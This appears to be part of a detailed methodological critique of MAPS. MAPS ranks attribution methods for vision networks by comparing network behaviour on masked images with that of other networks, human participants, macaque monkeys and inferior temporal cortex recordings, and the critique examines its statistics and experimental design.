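3. Make masked images from the open network's maps, show the same images to both networks and correlate their accuracy patterns.
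4. Rank the methods by map similarity and by behavioural similarity, and correlate the two rankings.

Map similarity is the average inverse distance between the two networks' maps. Let $A_{m,i}$ be the open network's map of photograph $i$ by method $m$, and $A'_{m,i}$ the closed network's map. Then

$$G_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\lVert A_{m,i} - A'_{m,i}\rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

The L2 distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Behavioural similarity $B_{m,p}$ is the Spearman correlation, across photographs, between the two networks' image-level scores on masked images made with method $m$ and pixel budget $p$. The calibration result at budget $p$ is the Spearman correlation, across methods, between $G_m$ and $B_{m,p}$. Muzellec and colleagues calculated it for all 12 budgets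 and reported the highest value for each closed network.

Here is an invented case with four methods and two photographs:

| Method | Distance, photo 1 | Distance, photo 2 | Map similarity | Rank | Behavioural similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed-gradient saliency | 2 | 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 | 0.225 | 2 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 5 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.74 | 2 |
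| Deconvolution | 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |

For smoothed-gradient saliency, map similarity is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375. The rankings differ only in the order of integrated gradients and occlusion, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. This is weak evidence of a match because four methods have only 24 possible orders, and 4 of them correlate with any given ranking at 0.8 or more, so a random order would do this well one time in six.

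### What the calibrations found

In a 2024 vision-science abstract, Alghetaa and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the open network and AlexNet as the closed one, and found a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.003). In their conference paper of the same year, they used ten methods, 200 photographs and masked images from six networks, and reported a correlation of about 0.7 for all of them. The 2025 calibration covered 11 networks and 12 methods. Muzellec and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 for ResNet-50 and write that the test recovered the ordering in "most models", so it presumably failed in some.

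The p-values are hard to reconcile with the number of methods. A correlation of 0.65 between two rankings of ten methods has a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, and a p-value of 0.003 would require about 18 methods. The abstract does not give the number of methods, and its analysis may have counted each method at several budgets. For ResNet-50 in 2025, the paper reports p = 0.04 and 11 degrees of freedom. Twelve methods give 10 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.01, so the reported p-value is conservative. It may be an average over several subsets of the images.

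To create those subsets, Muzellec and colleagues set aside the 40 photographs for the human experiments, randomly divided the other 160 into halves of 80, and repeated the division 20 times. They used one half to choose each network's partner and the best and worst attribution methods, and the other half to evaluate them. This keeps selection and evaluation apart within a single split, but they made the final choices by averaging over all 20 splits. Each photograph had only about a one in a million chance of never landing in a selection half, so the choices drew on all 160. This overlap should hardly affect the correlation between rankings, because they chose the partners using whole photographs. But it could exaggerate the advantage of the best method over the worst, since a method that happened to do well on these photographs would be selected and also score well in the evaluation.

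Averaged over all pairs of networks, behavioural similarity was highest for smoothed-gradient saliency (0.73). The other methods, in descending order, were input times gradient, integrated gradients, input times gradient averaged over noisy copies, guided backpropagation, GradientSHAP, gradient saliency, occlusion, feature permutation, feature ablation, Deconvolution averaged over noisy copies, and plain Deconvolution (0.66).

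The 12 methods therefore fall within a range of 0.07. A single correlation of 0.70 over 80 photographs has a standard error of about 0.06. The comparison between methods is more precise than that because it averages over pairs of networks and uses the same photographs for every method, so the difference between the best and worst methods may well be real. The order in the middle is much less certain. Even with the worst method, the networks had a consistency of 0.66, which suggests that most of their agreement comes from finding the same photographs hard, whatever the mask.

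Muzellec and colleagues support the difference between the ends of the ranking with a test on a related measure, the correlation between behaviour on whole photographs and on masked ones. Smoothed-gradient saliency beat Deconvolution on this measure (p < 0.001). But each data point was one pair of networks at one pixel budget, so the same photographs and networks recur across many points. A test that treats these points as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

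### Is the distance between maps a good ground truth?

The calibration can only be as good as the map similarities it tries to recover. Muzellec and colleagues checked whether these depended on the choice of distance by comparing L2 with L1, which adds up absolute differences, and LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a trained network. L2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with L1 and 0.51 with LPIPS. Muzellec and colleagues overstate the agreement when they call the rank orders nearly identical. For roughly bell-shaped data, two measures with a correlation of 0.51 rank two items in opposite orders about a third of the time.

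The check also used only one network (ConvNeXt) and one method (smoothed-gradient saliency) on 50 photographs, so it shows how far the measures agree when ranking photographs. The calibration ranks methods, and a distance could rank photographs sensibly but still be systematically biased towards some methods.

This could happen because methods produce numbers on different scales, and scale affects the distances between maps but not the masks. Multiplying all of a method's maps by 100 would shrink $G_m$ by nearly a factor of 100 and leave behaviour unchanged. Muzellec and colleagues rescaled every map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when they measured how much methods disagree, but they don't mention doing so for the calibration. If they didn't, the ground truth partly ranks methods by scale. That would probably have weakened the correlation with behaviour, although it could also have produced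 a spurious one.

In his sharpness study, Al-Ghetaa scaled all maps to run from 0 to 1, but this scaling can make unrelated maps appear similar if each has one extreme pixel. Suppose two unrelated maps each have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 50,176 pixels. The distance between them is about 91, so their similarity is 0.011. If each map instead has one extreme pixel, in a different place, that forces all its other scores below 0.01, the distance falls to about 1.7 and the similarity rises to about 0.6. Rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 avoids this, because the distance then depends only on the correlation between the maps.

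Al-Ghetaa chose L2 because it had given good sharpness at his mask cutoff. His own results make this less clear, because LPIPS gave greater sharpness than the simpler measures once the masks kept less than about the top 20 percent of pixels, and his masks kept the top 15 percent. He had also measured sharpness on masked images, whereas the calibration applies L2 to the maps themselves.

The formula also changed between the studies. Al-Ghetaa took the inverse of the average distance, and Muzellec and colleagues took the average of the inverses. If one method has distances of 1 and 9 and another has distances of 4 and 4, the second method scores higher on the inverse of the average (0.25 against 0.20), but the first scores higher on the average of the inverses (0.56 against 0.25). The newer formula gives a lot of weight to the few photographs on which two maps are very close.

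### How much agreement to expect by chance

The correlation between two random rankings of $n$ methods has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.30 for 12 methods. A correlation of 0.70 or higher at a single budget chosen in advance would be good evidence, because it would occur by chance in roughly 0.6 percent of cases.

Muzellec and colleagues used 12 pixel budgets and reported the best result. If the 12 correlations were independent, the highest would average about 0.49, which is 1.63 standard deviations above zero, and it would reach 0.70 by chance roughly 7 percent of the time. They are not independent, because the top 10 percent of pixels include the top 5 percent. If the results for each pair of budgets correlated at 0.8, the expected maximum would fall to about 0.22. The chance of reaching 0.70 is therefore somewhere between 0.6 and 7 percent, and it can't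 be estimated more closely from the published numbers.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* analyses the same problem in studies that measure several outcomes and report only those that came out significant. With $k$ outcomes and a cutoff $c$, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - P(Z_1 \le c, \dots, Z_k \le c)$$

which depends on how strongly the outcomes correlate. Muzellec and colleagues did not hide the other budgets. They state that they took the maximum, and they interpret it as showing that "there exists at least one" budget at which behaviour tracks map similarity. That is a weaker claim than a validated test, because with a person there are no map similarities to reveal which budget is the right one.

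Averaging over the 20 splits does not remove the problem, because every split uses the same methods and the same two networks. If the two rankings of methods agree by coincidence, they will tend to agree in every split. It is also unclear from the description whether the maximum was taken within each split before averaging, which would allow a different budget to be selected for each split and raise the result further.

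*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it circular analysis when researchers use the same data to select something and to test it. A simple remedy here would be to choose the best budget for ten of the networks, apply it to the eleventh, and repeat with each network left out in turn.

Several of the 12 methods are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent methods would. In the average ranking, both versions of Deconvolution are at the bottom, next to the three methods that remove or shuffle parts of the input, while input times gradient, its noisy-copy version and integrated gradients are together near the top. Gradient saliency and its smoothed version are an exception, in seventh and first place. If the 12 methods were six pairs that always ranked next to each other, the standard deviation would rise to 0.45, and the expected maximum over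 12 independent budgets would be about 0.70, the value reported for ResNet-50. Assuming independent budgets is unrealistic and overstates the problem, but treating all 12 methods as separate evidence understates it.

### What a fair null would be

The real analysis could take the highest of 12 correlations, one for each budget, so a fair chance baseline has to do the same. One would keep the 12 behavioural rankings fixed, shuffle the method names in the map-similarity ranking, correlate the shuffled ranking with all 12 behavioural rankings, and keep the highest value. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the distribution of the maximum under chance, and it preserves the overlap between budgets without having to estimate it. Closely related methods should move together in each shuffle, because shuffling them separately would treat them as independent.

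A more powerful version of the test would use all 11 networks, applying the same shuffle to every pair and averaging the maxima. This would show whether the calibration works overall. Counting how many networks pass separately would be misleading, because the networks share the same methods and photographs.

Shuffling names only tests whether the two rankings are related. To test whether behaviour reveals something specific to one pair of networks, that pair's behaviour should also be compared with the map-similarity ranking of a different pair. If the behaviour of ResNet-50 and VGG19 matched the map similarities of AlexNet and a vision transformer as well as it matched their own, the correlation would reflect attribution methods in general.

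In the MAPS calibration, networks with random weights would provide another baseline, showing how similar two maps are when their networks have learned nothing in common. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses such networks to test explanations of a weather-forecasting network, comparing the trained network's maps with those of five copies with random weights. The trained network's maps always correlated less with the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps did with each other. The study avoids Spearman correlation for comparing maps because the many scores near zero would inflate it.

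### Agreement that comes from the method alone

Two further problems can be inferred from the design of the calibration, but Muzellec and colleagues report no measurements that would show how serious they are.

The 12 comparisons between ResNet-50 and VGG19 differ only in the attribution method. The visual strategies the two networks share stay the same, so they cannot explain why one method gives more similar maps than another. The differences must come from the methods or from how each method interacts with the two networks. A high correlation could therefore arise if some general property of a method made both the maps and the behaviour more similar for any two networks.

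Smoothness is a plausible candidate. A smooth method marks a broad region, usually on the object, and two broad regions on the same object overlap even if the networks rely on different details inside it. The masked image also shows a connected piece of the object, which may be easy or hard for both networks to recognize for ordinary reasons. A speckled method produces maps that differ pixel by pixel and masks made of fragments, to which each network may respond erratically. If smoothness correlated at 0.84 with both map similarity and behavioural similarity, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70 between them.

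Some evidence suggests that maps can be similar for reasons unrelated to what networks have learned. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised a network's weights in stages, starting from the output. Smoothed-gradient maps still correlated with the originals at 0.75 after the classifier was randomised and at 0.81 after the last feature block was too. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were also randomised. For Grad-CAM, it fell to 0.39 when only the classifier was randomised. Much of a smoothed-gradient map may therefore reflect edges and textures in the photograph, which would be the same for any two networks.

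Other evidence is less favourable to this explanation. Sarpong and Commey report that smoothed-gradient saliency passed an earlier randomisation test, while Deconvolution and guided backpropagation failed it, but they note that the outcome depends on implementation, architecture and data. On chest X-rays, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that smoothed gradients gave the least similar maps across two architectures and Grad-CAM the most similar. That fits the idea that coarse maps agree more, but it means that smoothing a gradient is not enough to make maps agree.

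The average ranking of methods doesn't look like a ranking by smoothness either. Occlusion scores whole patches, so its maps should be among the smoothest, but it came eighth. Input times gradient, which is usually speckled, came second. Perhaps a different property matters, such as how widely a mask scatters its pixels. Two networks may treat widely scattered pixels much as they treat the whole photograph, and step 1 chose the networks for agreeing on whole photographs. One could measure smoothness and scatter for every method and check whether the calibration still works after accounting for them, although 12 methods allow only limited correction.

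A better design would hold the method fixed and vary the networks. Eleven networks form 55 pairs, and for each method one could test whether pairs with more similar maps also behave more similarly on the masked images. Because every pair would use the same method, the method's general properties could not produce that result. The 55 pairs are not independent, since each network appears in ten of them, so the null distribution should come from shuffling the networks' names. Muzellec and colleagues already have the maps needed. A general resemblance between networks could still make maps and behaviour agree, but this analysis would come much closer to testing whether behaviour reveals shared strategies.

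Even then, similar maps would not guarantee similar computations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass of an attribution method as a distribution over paths through the network. The distance between two such distributions could distinguish a trained network from one with randomised weights even where their maps looked alike.

### The calibrated quantity and the chosen method

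The calibration tests whether behavioural similarity rises and falls with map similarity across methods. Muzellec and colleagues then chose smoothed-gradient saliency as the best method because it had the highest average behavioural similarity. If the calibration holds, this is roughly the method whose maps differ least between networks. They describe it as the method that best captures shared visual strategies, which is a different property.

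A Sobel filter, which marks edges, gives every network the same map of a photograph. All its distances would be 0, each photograph would have a similarity of $1/10^{-8}$, or 100 million, and the filter would rank first in map similarity. Networks might also agree well on masked images that show the edges of objects. The filter could then be chosen as the best method even though its maps contain no information about what a network uses.

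High behavioural similarity can still help filter out bad methods. If a method's maps were mostly noise, they would differ between networks, and its masks would probably hide useful pixels at random. But the score measures agreement between networks, which doesn't show that the maps are faithful or human-like. The experiments with people use a different measure, the correlation between accuracy on masked images and accuracy on whole photographs, which the calibration never compared with map similarity.

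Muzellec and colleagues do not calibrate the choice of network. Step 1 pairs a closed network with the one that behaves most like it, and the same rule selects a network to stand in for people, but they do not report whether the partner chosen this way has the most similar maps. They could check by ranking each network's ten possible partners by behaviour on whole photographs and by map similarity. Similar behaviour may be a poor guide to similar maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several frozen networks to predict how authentic people judge images to be. The better networks usually gave stable maps when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, but the researchers could not tell from good predictions which cues people had used. The early abstract is somewhat reassuring about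 the pairing, since ResNet-50 and AlexNet gave a correlation of 0.65 even though AlexNet is much older and less accurate. ResNet-50 and VGG19 had a consistency of 0.74 on whole photographs, while the network that best matched people reached only 0.53, so the human experiments rely on a looser match than the one between the two networks for which Muzellec and colleagues report the 0.70.

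## What the test found in people and monkeys

The group behind MAPS has shown masked images to people in two studies. The 2024 study tested 70 combinations of network and attribution method, with few answers for each, and the 2025 study tested two combinations more thoroughly. Smoothed-gradient saliency was the preferred method both times, paired with VGG-16 in 2024 and ConvNeXt in 2025.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
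|---|---|---|
| Candidate combinations | 7 networks × 10 methods | 11 networks × 12 methods |
| Combinations that people saw | 70 | 2 |
| Photographs | 50 | 40 |
| Pixel budgets | one (15 percent) | six |
| Trials with masked images | about 35,000 | at least 8,640 |
| Main comparison | people and network on the same masked images | people on masked images and people on whole photographs |

### Seventy candidates at one pixel budget

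Al-Ghetaa could not afford to test people on all 200 photographs, so he drew 50 at random. He masked each one with 70 different maps, which gave 3,500 masked images. He recruited 100 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and each did about 350 trials. For every combination, he correlated people's accuracy pattern on the masked images with the network's. The calibration on pairs of networks had tested this kind of behavioural similarity.

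VGG-16 with smoothed-gradient saliency scored highest, at 0.45, and ResNet-50 was the next best network. Alghetaa and colleagues report the same winner and score in their conference paper, where they call the winner a "working hypothesis" about the human attribution map. They report 300 pooled participants instead of 100, so the number of answers used to compute the score is uncertain.

If the thesis's count is right, each masked image received only about ten answers, roughly one for each distractor. With ten answers and a true accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Al-Ghetaa scored people with the sensitivity index $d'$, which is infinite when every answer to an image is correct. With ten answers, this would happen for about a third of the images that people get right 90 percent of the time, and he doesn't mention correcting for it.

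The winning score is probably too high, because he picked the winner and measured its score on the same data. With 50 photographs, a single correlation of 0.45 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.20 to 0.65. If all 70 combinations had a true correlation with people of 0.14 and their errors were independent, the best would still reach 0.45 on average. The real inflation is smaller, because every combination used the same photographs and the errors are therefore not independent. But the data can't separate VGG-16 from the networks just behind it.

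Al-Ghetaa also writes that VGG-16 came close to the noise ceiling, and he suggests that it matches people nearly as well as the data allow. He calculated the ceiling as the average correlation between random halves of the human answers, and he describes no correction for each half containing only half of the trials. Without one, the ceiling is too low, and coming close to it mostly shows that the human data were noisy. For example, if the halves correlated at 0.50, a score of 0.45 would look like 90 percent of the maximum. With the Spearman–Brown correction, the reliability of the full data would be 0.67 and the ceiling for a network would be √0.67, or 0.82, so the same score would be 55 percent of the maximum.

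### From seventy candidates to two

Before anyone saw a masked image, Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt as the network because its accuracy pattern on whole photographs correlated best with people's, and smoothed-gradient saliency as the method because it ranked first in the comparisons between networks. For contrast, they also made masks from ConvNeXt with Deconvolution, the method that ranked last. People saw masks from 2 of the 132 possible combinations of network and method.

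Choosing the method in advance avoids the inflation that affects the 2024 winner, since the 40 photographs shown to people played no part in the choice. But the experiment can't show whether another combination would have done better. VGG-16 was among the 11 networks in 2025, but it did worse than ConvNeXt on whole photographs, and people never saw its masks. ConvNeXt is not among the six networks that Al-Ghetaa lists in his comparison of architectures. The second study neither contradicts nor confirms the first about which network is best.

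The evidence for the method is somewhat better. Smoothed-gradient saliency ranked first in the 2024 test with people and again in a 2025 ranking that used only networks. The studies share several networks and take their photographs from the same collection, so the second result is not a full replication. Still, if the winner in one study were arbitrary, it would have had only about a one in twelve chance of also coming first in the other.

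The 2024 data could also test the rule that the 2025 study used to choose its network. This would mean ranking the seven networks twice, by how well they match people on whole photographs and by how well they do so on masked images. If the rankings disagreed, the network that behaves most like people on whole photographs would probably be a poor source of masks.

### What people did with the masks

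In the 2025 experiment, 56 participants saw the 40 photographs at six pixel budgets. On the masks made with smoothed-gradient saliency, their accuracy was high at every budget. The lowest was 0.84, with a standard error of 0.02, at the 5 percent budget. Consistency with their own accuracy on whole photographs was lowest at the 10 percent budget, at 0.40 with an error of 0.05.

The accuracy of 0.84 is good evidence that the selected pixels are useful, since people needed about 20 percent of the pixels to reach 0.83 on Bubbles images. The budgets may not be strictly comparable, because a mask made from a colour map can show more pixels than its nominal budget. Muzellec and colleagues describe the curve as a plateau followed by a sharp decline, as with Bubbles. But 0.84 is far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the selected pixels must stop being sufficient at a budget well below 10 percent,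 and probably below 5.

The consistency figure of 0.40 is less impressive. Muzellec and colleagues call it high, although they had treated 0.38 on the hand-made cut-outs as a failure. The masks did better at other budgets, but at 10 percent of the pixels they preserved people's pattern no better than the cut-outs did. Consistency was also lower at 10 percent than at 5, which is odd because the larger mask contains all the pixels of the smaller one. With only 40 photographs, this difference is probably noise.

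People also saw the Deconvolution masks. A supplementary figure shows that as the budget shrank, their accuracy fell faster with these masks than with smoothed-gradient saliency masks. Consistency also fell quickly with Deconvolution but stayed fairly stable with smoothed-gradient saliency. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the choice of method matters for people, because they saw both kinds of mask, but Muzellec and colleagues give no statistical test for it. The comparison also covers only the two methods at the ends of the ranking, and a ranking unrelated to people would put two methods in the right order half of the time. The experiment left out the ten methods in between, although people had seen masks from several of them in 2024.

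The number of trials is also unclear. Muzellec and colleagues report 8,640 for the whole experiment, but at 36 responses per masked image, that total covers only one method. Either the experiment had 17,280 trials, or each masked image received 18 responses instead of 36.

### Were the masks better than Bubbles?

Muzellec and colleagues write that the masks outperformed Bubbles. The accuracy data support this, because people did better on the masks at all six budgets. For consistency, they report a one-sided test with p = 0.07, which does not establish a difference by the usual standard of 0.05. The consistency result matters most because MAPS relies on consistency to judge whether an explanation fits people.

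Widely scattered pixels can make the task easier regardless of which pixels people normally use, so higher accuracy alone does not show that a mask better reflects human strategy. The Bubbles maps also came from a fairly weak version of the technique.

Memory may have helped people more with the masks than with Bubbles. The rule that nobody saw an image twice must refer to masked versions, not the underlying photographs. If 56 people shared 8,640 trials equally, each did about 154 trials on 40 photographs, seeing every photograph about four times. With 17,280 trials, it would be nearly eight times.

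A participant who has seen half of the pixels in a photograph of a bear can then recognise the same bear from 5 percent of them, and the paper doesn't describe any ordering of the budgets that would prevent this. In the Bubbles experiments, by contrast, 143 participants shared 9,960 trials, or about 70 each, and saw each photograph less than twice on average. Each experiment used a single visibility level, so nobody had seen an easier version of a photograph unless they took part in more than one experiment.

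The difference would tend to raise accuracy on the masks, especially at small budgets. One could check for this effect by using only each participant's first encounter with each photograph. That would leave up to 56 × 40 = 2,240 trials, or about nine per photograph at each budget if all came from one method. That is too few to estimate the image-level pattern well, but enough to compare average accuracy.

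### A network in place of people

Muzellec and colleagues then asked whether the masking experiment needs human participants. They gave the masked images to ConvNeXt and correlated its accuracy pattern with people's pattern on whole photographs. The match was about as good as the one between people's answers to Bubbles images and people's answers to whole photographs. A paired test across the six budgets found no significant difference (t(5) = 0.432, p = 0.684).

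The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal, especially with six data points. The paper doesn't give the average difference, but dividing any assumed value by the test statistic, 0.432, gives its standard error. If the average difference in consistency was 0.02, the standard error was 0.02/0.432 = 0.046, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.14. The standard procedure for claiming equivalence is to choose a margin beforehand, say 0.05, and show that the 90 percent interval fits inside it. This result would pass only if the average difference was smaller than 0.009.

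There is a further difficulty with this comparison. ConvNeXt already resembles people on whole photographs, with a consistency of 0.53, and a mask that hardly disturbs the network will preserve most of that resemblance. Let $a$ be the correlation between the network's scores and people's scores on whole photographs, and $b$ the correlation between the network's scores on masked and on whole photographs. If the changes that masking causes have nothing to do with people, then the correlation between the network's masked scores and people's whole-photograph scores is

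$$r = ab$$

With $a$ = 0.53, a method with $b$ = 0.9 would score 0.48 and a method with $b$ = 0.6 would score 0.32. The gap would come entirely from how much each mask disturbed the network, but it would look like evidence that the first method is closer to human vision. Even a mask that leaves every pixel visible, and so contains no explanation, would have $b$ = 1 and score 0.53.

Muzellec and colleagues had already found, using only networks, that behaviour on smoothed-gradient masks stays closer to behaviour on whole photographs than behaviour on Deconvolution masks does. Smoothed-gradient saliency should therefore do better in this comparison too, whatever people look at. A partial correlation would be more informative, because it tests whether $r$ exceeds $ab$, that is, whether the network's scores on masked images help to predict people's accuracy once its scores on whole photographs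 are known. One could calculate it from the existing data.

### Which trials the method saves

Muzellec and colleagues write that MAPS needed no human trials beyond about 4,000 on whole photographs. They also ran a large experiment with masked images, which is consistent with that claim if the experiment was used to check the maps rather than make them.

| Purpose of the trials | Bubbles | MAPS |
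|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on the 40 whole photographs | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| Making the maps | 36,000 | 0 |
| Showing people what the maps select | 9,960 | 8,640 or 17,280 |

The middle row shows where the method saves work. A network can produce a map for a new photograph in seconds, while Bubbles needed 900 human trials for each one. This saving depends on whether researchers can trust ConvNeXt and smoothed-gradient saliency on photographs whose masks nobody has checked. The evidence for that trust would come from the trials in the bottom row, which cover 40 photographs of ten kinds of object.

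The 4,320 trials also don't include all the data needed to choose the network. ConvNeXt's consistency of 0.53 is based on people's answers to 1,280 whole photographs, and 4,320 trials would give each photograph only three or four answers. For a different task, such as judging medical scans, a researcher would have to collect such data again and find a network that matches people on it. Muzellec and colleagues expect that the human experiments could then shrink to what they call "lightweight validation". This is plausible, but they haven't yet tried the procedure on a second task.

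### Six budgets as the sample

The paper states that its tests are two-sided unless it says otherwise. The reported values do not all fit that rule. These are the four comparisons that involve people, with both p-values recalculated from the published statistics:

| Comparison | Statistic | Reported p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy: masks against Bubbles | Wilcoxon, 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
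| People's consistency: masks against Bubbles | t(5) = 1.746 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| Consistency with people: ConvNeXt on masks against people on Bubbles images | t(5) = 0.432 | 0.684 | not applicable | 0.684 |
| ConvNeXt's consistency with people: smoothed-gradient saliency against Deconvolution | t(5) = 1.888 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.118 |

The last row contains an error. A t-value of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom cannot give p = 0.009, which would need a t of about 3.5 for a one-sided test or 4.1 for a two-sided one. The p-value is most likely a typo for 0.059, although the t-value could be wrong instead. If the t-value is right, the comparison is not significant, and this test does not support the paper's statement that the best method is significantly better than the worst at predicting people.

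These figures come from the version of 14 October 2025. A second version followed a day later, and Muzellec and colleagues list the paper as under revision at *Communications Psychology*, so they may correct the figures in the final text.

The p-value of 0.016 for accuracy is the smallest possible in a one-sided Wilcoxon test with six pairs. If there were no real difference, each pair would favour the masks with probability 1/2, and all six would do so with probability 1/64. Like the other tests, this one assumes that the six pairs are independent.

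The six differences are not independent, because the budgets share the same 40 photographs, and the masks for one budget contain the masks for every smaller one. All six consistency scores also use the same human pattern on whole photographs. If a few photographs happen to favour one method, they will favour it at most budgets. The six differences will then agree closely for that reason alone, and a paired t-test will treat this agreement as precision.

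The size of the error depends on how strongly the differences at the six budgets correlate with one another. Call this correlation $\rho$ and assume that it is the same for every pair of budgets. The variance of the average difference is then proportional to $1 + 5\rho$, while the test estimates it as if it were proportional to $1 - \rho$. The t-value comes out too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+5\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

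If $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is √7, or about 2.6, and the t-value of 1.746 for consistency would shrink to 0.66. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, but 0.5 seems a modest guess for masks that overlap this much.

A better test would resample the photographs and the participants, which would need no new trials. Each of several thousand repetitions would draw 40 photographs with replacement, recalculate both curves at every budget, and record the average gap between them. The spread of the gaps would show how much the result depends on these particular photographs, which matters to anyone who wants to use the method on others.

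### Two monkeys

Macaques are the closest available animal model of human object recognition, and experimenters can record from their neurons. Muzellec and colleagues tested two adult male rhesus macaques on an iPad in their home cage. On each trial, the monkey saw a photograph for 100 milliseconds and then touched the matching picture. Both monkeys had already learned the task with other photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Across the 40 photographs from the human experiments, the pooled monkey pattern correlated with the human one at 0.79, so the two species found largely the same photographs hard.

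A ResNet-50 trained by self-supervision, on photographs without labels, best matched the monkeys on whole photographs. This network appears in the main text's account of the behavioural comparison, but ConvNeXt appears in the figure caption, so it is uncertain which network produced the curves. Muzellec and colleagues gave the network masked images at six budgets and correlated its accuracy pattern with the monkeys' pattern on whole photographs. Smoothed-gradient saliency again did better than Deconvolution (t(5) = 2.79, one-sided p = 0.019).

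They write that this correlation approached the one between monkeys and people, and conclude that MAPS captures visual strategies that the two species share. But the monkeys never saw a masked image. Only the network's input changed between the two methods, so the result may just reflect that Deconvolution masks disturb the network more. That result would follow from $r = ab$ even if the monkeys made no particular use of the selected pixels.

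The monkey comparison has the same weakness as the human ones, because its sample is again the six budgets. If the differences between budgets correlated at 0.5, the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.019 to about 0.17. Using two animals is typical for this kind of research, but the pooled data can't show whether the result holds in each.

### What the neurons add

The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway where activity reflects which object is in view. Muzellec and colleagues implanted grids of 96 electrodes and averaged the activity at each site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. Each recording gives a graded response at every site, rather than the single correct or incorrect answer of a behavioural trial, so a network's predictions can fail in many more ways.

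To compare the network with the neurons, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a whole layer's activity to the firing rate at each recording site. The score is the share of the site's variance that this sum explains, adjusted for the site's reliability. The network received masked images, while the neural data came from whole photographs. With smoothed-gradient masks, the network kept most of its ability to predict the neurons over a wide range of budgets, but with Deconvolution masks it lost this ability quickly (t(5) = 2.91, one-sided p = 0.017).

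It is unclear exactly what this test compared. The methods section and the figure caption describe predicting firing rates, but the results section describes using a decoder to read the object's identity from the neurons and correlating the decoder's performance with the network's behaviour on masked images. It is also unclear whether the researchers fitted the weights once on whole photographs or again at each budget. Weights fitted once would show whether a mask preserves the network's activity, whereas refitted weights would show only that the activity still contains the information in some form.

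The result shows that smoothed-gradient masks preserve the part of the network's activity that resembles the brain's, which the network's final answers couldn't show. On either reading, though, the neurons responded to whole photographs, so the result doesn't show which pixels they depended on. Muzellec and colleagues go further when they conclude that the masks isolate features the brain treats as relevant to behaviour. The neural comparison does include a useful reference line, the network's score on whole photographs, which shows how much the masks lower the score. The reference line in the behavioural figure is the correlation between monkeys and people, which doesn't show the effect of masking.

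A network that predicts neurons well can still differ from the brain in ways that affect its attribution maps. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used neurons to predict a network's units, the reverse of the usual comparison. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, they found no such asymmetry. An attribution map reflects every unit that influences the class score, including those without a counterpart in the brain. The map may therefore highlight pixels that matter only to those units, and a high score for predicting neurons would not reveal this.

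### Intervening in the brain

The neural comparison is a correlation, and Muzellec and colleagues suggest causal tests as the next step, by silencing the parts of the cortex that correspond to the features a mask selects. A related experiment shows what such a test involves and how difficult it is. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) passed small currents through electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques and used a network to predict how this would change the animals' choices.

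Ordinary networks have no physical layout, so there is nowhere to apply a current. Mehrer and colleagues used networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet, trained so that neighbouring units respond alike. They recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images and found the position on the sheet where a simulated electrode grid best matched the real one. They then simulated currents at different sites and, for each site, generated sequences of seven images that changed gradually along the dimension to which the site was tuned. The first and last images were the possible answers. They stimulated the monkeys using the sites and sequences for which the network predicted the largest shift in choices.

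In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted shifts tended to have larger actual shifts, with correlations of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. But the average shift was not reliably greater than zero. In a second experiment with more candidate sites, stimulation shifted the choices (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was only 0.09. That experiment used one monkey because the signal from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that no single experiment showed both effects, and that they still need to compare their chosen sites and images with randomly selected ones. The technique is promising, but it isn't yet precise enough to decide between two attribution maps.

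Stimulation also acts on neurons rather than pixels, so testing a map requires connecting the two. Suppose a map ranks the trunk highly in some photographs of elephants and the ears in others. An experimenter could find recording sites that respond to a trunk shown alone, silence them briefly, and measure how much accuracy drops on each group of photographs. If the map describes what the monkey uses, accuracy should drop more on the photographs where the map ranks the trunk highly. Comparing the two groups controls for a general loss of the ability to recognise elephants. The silencing would have to spare neurons that respond to ears, which may be hard because the cortex does not neatly separate neurons that respond to different parts of an animal.

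A simpler intervention is to show the monkeys masked images. If a map selects the pixels that the animals use, masking the rest should preserve both their accuracy pattern and the pattern of activity in the inferior temporal cortex. Masks from smoothed-gradient saliency should then preserve both better than Deconvolution masks of equal area and similar fragment size. The monkeys in the 2025 study already knew the task and worked through 1,320 whole photographs. Masking the 40 photographs with two methods at six budgets would have added 480 images.

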